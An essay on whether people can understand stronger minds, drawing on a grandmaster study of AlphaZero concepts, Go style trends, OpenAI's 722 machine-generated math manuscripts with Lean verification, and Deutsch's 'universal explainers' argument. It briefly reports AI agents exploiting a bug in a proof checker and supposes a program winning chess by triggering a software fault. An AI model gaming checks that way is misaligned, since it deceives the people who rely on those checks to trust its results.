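Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. They first tried puzzles without help, usually four for each concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts in words or told the players which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

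| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The published table gives the last two players gains of 16 and 6 points, but its own counts work out at 17 and 9.)

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop further forward, provoked Black into advancing a pawn to drive it away, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king. This let White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later, normally a bad trade of nine points for six, and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not advanced.

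Strong players are familiar with provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination surprised them, especially a queen sacrifice whose benefits come slowly. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of the four afterwards. Players called such ideas "not natural" and hard to spot, but they could follow them. None of the published examples resembles the "translogic" of the higher minds in Orion's Arm.

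It is less certain whether the players understood the concepts. Schut and colleagues could not say exactly what the puzzles for a concept had in common, even after comparing the concept with known ones. A player might learn to find such moves without being able to state the reason, much as children learn grammar. The scores only measure how well the players predicted AlphaZero's moves. They can also underestimate the players' understanding because, according to the preprint, players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another.

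With so few players, luck could account for some of the improvement. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If the lessons had no effect, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of at least eight rises among the ten concepts that changed. Schut and colleagues make the result look more certain than this by reporting an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error (the typical size of a chance variation) of only 0.12. But because the changes are whole numbers of puzzles, that average and that pattern of rises and falls require a standard error of at least 0.3.

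The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who, like one of the student networks, studied random AlphaZero positions. The players may have improved partly because the first round taught them to look for odd moves. The researchers raise this possibility but think such experienced players look for odd moves anyway. They present the study as a proof of concept and call for a larger one.

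### What players have learned since

Professional Go players have studied superhuman programs for a decade, since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Marc Lanctot, who worked on AlphaGo, recalls his delight at a 2023 study that found the creative moves of such programs had improved people's play. Players have thus learned from a stronger mind on a much larger scale than the four grandmasters did, though not under controlled conditions.

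*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) tracks one feature of style, called strategic tension, in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension is high when the fates of many separate groups of stones depend on one another. It stayed fairly level until 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has remained high. Professionals now come close to strong programs on this measure.

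The rise in tension began eight years before AlphaGo's victory, so AlphaGo can't explain it. Cerioli and colleagues note that the rise coincided with improvements in earlier programs, but they can't establish the cause from their data. More tension also doesn't necessarily mean more skill, because beginners create even more of it by starting fights they can't coordinate. In even positions, people's error rates climb steadily through the late middle game, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low. Professionals may have found it easier to learn which positions to aim for than how to play them.

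Another test of understanding is whether a lesson still works when circumstances change. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examines a different network, which plays standard chess at a rating of 2,750 but falls close to amateur level in Chess960, where the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order. Much of what looks like deep insight in such a network may be familiarity with standard positions. AlphaZero's concepts might transfer better to Chess960, but the experiment with the grandmasters used only standard chess, so it can't show whether they would recognise the same ideas there.

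Programs may also become better teachers. *AI Finds A Way* points out that some models can now give reasons for their moves in English. But a fluent explanation might differ from what led the model to choose the move. Researchers could check the explanations by testing whether people who hear them do better on new positions than people who see only the moves.

### Checking 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the company gave the model about 4,000 problems. An average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*,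 citing *Scientific American*, reports that nearly all of them came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt.

Many of the proofs have a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A program confirms that each step follows from the definitions and earlier steps by fixed rules. A proof of a million steps takes longer to check than one of a hundred, but the program checks both the same way. Checking a proof this way doesn't require understanding why it works, so people can become highly confident that a theorem is true while understanding almost nothing of its proof.

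People still have to understand what the theorem claims. Suppose someone translates a result about a kind of shape into Lean but defines the shape so strictly that no such shape exists. Every statement about these shapes is then trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof that has nothing to do with the original problem. People must also trust the checking program, and that trust can be misplaced, as in Genewein and colleagues' example of AI agents exploiting a bug in a proof checker.

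Much of the collection remains unverified. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) says that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version. Mathematicians have to check the rest by reading the arguments themselves. The article also reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October after someone found a sign error, and revised 14 others. The withdrawals explain the lower number in the article's title.

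International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the boldest claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science and a result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Mathematicians had not confirmed these claims, and the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings. OpenAI did not publish its prompts, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how much help the model had. Even a perfect Lean proof does not show that a result is new or important.

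Understanding the proofs will take longer than checking them. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the advisory group described publication as the start of a process, because people still need time to understand the work and fit it into existing mathematics. Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true partly because the reason may help them prove something else. OpenAI has already separated responsibility for a proof from authorship of its ideas. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which accompanied an earlier release, its staff took responsibility for the correctness of arguments a model had generated.

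If one specialist needed a month to understand each family of results, they would need 31 years for all 372. A hundred specialists could finish in four months if each knew the right fields. Genewein and colleagues imagine that almost anyone could commission a batch like this for a few dollars. Each paper might be comprehensible, but people would understand a shrinking share of the whole, as Hall expected with hyperhuman AI.

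### Deutsch's argument that people can understand anything

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything another mind could explain. If he is right, zones of silence like Golem's cannot prevent humans from understanding what higher minds understand.

Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks the same is true of minds that can create and criticise explanations of any kind. In his view, such a mind can gain only speed and memory, and people can get more of both from their machines.

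The argument's weak step is from calculating to understanding. With a pencil and enough paper and time, Ben could work through AlphaZero's program and predict each of its moves, but he still wouldn't know why they were good. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point about language, imagining a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word. Deutsch can reply that understanding takes creative thought, which people can apply to any subject. That may be true, but the theory of computation doesn't prove it.

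His view has some historical support, since people keep inventing concepts that their ancestors lacked. But as in the dispute over Vinge's fast dog, no number of past successes can show that this process will never end.

A more practical reply is that even if Deutsch is right in principle, understanding could take too long. A person reading one step per second without sleep would need about 32,000 years to read a proof with a trillion steps. Readers can store the steps on paper, but they can think about only a few things at once. People get around this limit by grouping many facts under one concept, as an experienced chess player sees a safe king where a beginner sees six separate pieces. Nobody knows whether every important explanation can be compressed enough for a human mind to use.

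*Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that the move sequences that chess programs recommend often exceed the cognitive limits of most players, especially non-experts. Giving players the best line does not help if they can't find the right reply when the opponent deviates from it.

Some chess endings may have no explanation. Computers have solved all endings with up to seven pieces by working backwards from the final positions, and some forced wins take more than 500 moves. Experts who play through them see little purpose in most of the moves. There may be a plan that nobody has spotted, or the moves may work only because every alternative fails. If no shorter explanation exists, a superintelligence would not understand the win either and would only have the same table of answers. An inexplicable result is therefore evidence of higher understanding only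 if the machine has an explanation that people cannot grasp.

Deutsch's claim is about what people could understand with unlimited time and help. That matters for philosophy, but a government that has a week to decide whether to approve a machine's plan can't use an explanation that takes ten years to learn.

### Closed games and open worlds

Chess is a favourable setting for people to understand a stronger mind, because its rules never change, both players see the whole board, and centuries of study have produced a rich vocabulary for it. If champions had learned nothing from AlphaZero, that would have been strong evidence that stronger minds are opaque to weaker ones. The fact that they did learn from it is much weaker evidence that people could follow a superintelligence in politics or biology.

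David Manheim's contrast between bounded and possibly unbounded domains also applies outside games. He suggests that some practical tasks are bounded because the result has to suit people. A city designed by a superintelligence would be a bad city if nobody could find their way around it. A virus or a molecular machine, however, can work whether or not anyone understands it.

Even chess is bounded only as long as the players keep to the game. In the discussion that followed, one reader pointed out that computer chess runs on software, so a strong enough player might make apparently pointless moves that trigger a fault and win the game at once. Someone who knew only chess would find the moves baffling, but a programmer could explain them.

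Manheim accepts that machines could produce patterns we cannot follow, since people can already set puzzles that nobody can solve. He is more interested in whether a machine could reliably find such solutions where they matter. In the hardest chess endings, computers find perfect play by checking every position. This quickly becomes impossible as domains grow. A design involving 100 choices with ten options each has 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions. A superintelligence would need good intuitions about where to look, like the one that led AlphaGo to its famous 37th move against Lee Sedol.

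An invention can be permanently incomprehensible to people only if its domain has an unusual kind of order. That order must let a superintelligence find good solutions without checking every possibility, yet be impossible to express in terms people could learn. Molecular biology might be like this, or its principles might fit in a textbook. AlphaGo's move was at least partly learnable, since Go players have absorbed much of the style it came from.

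Another reader in the same discussion thought that most powerful technology would probably be explainable, just as a patient teacher with good textbooks could explain a nuclear bomb to someone from the sixteenth century. But the reader added that being explainable would make no difference to a war between sixteenth-century Britain and the modern United States.
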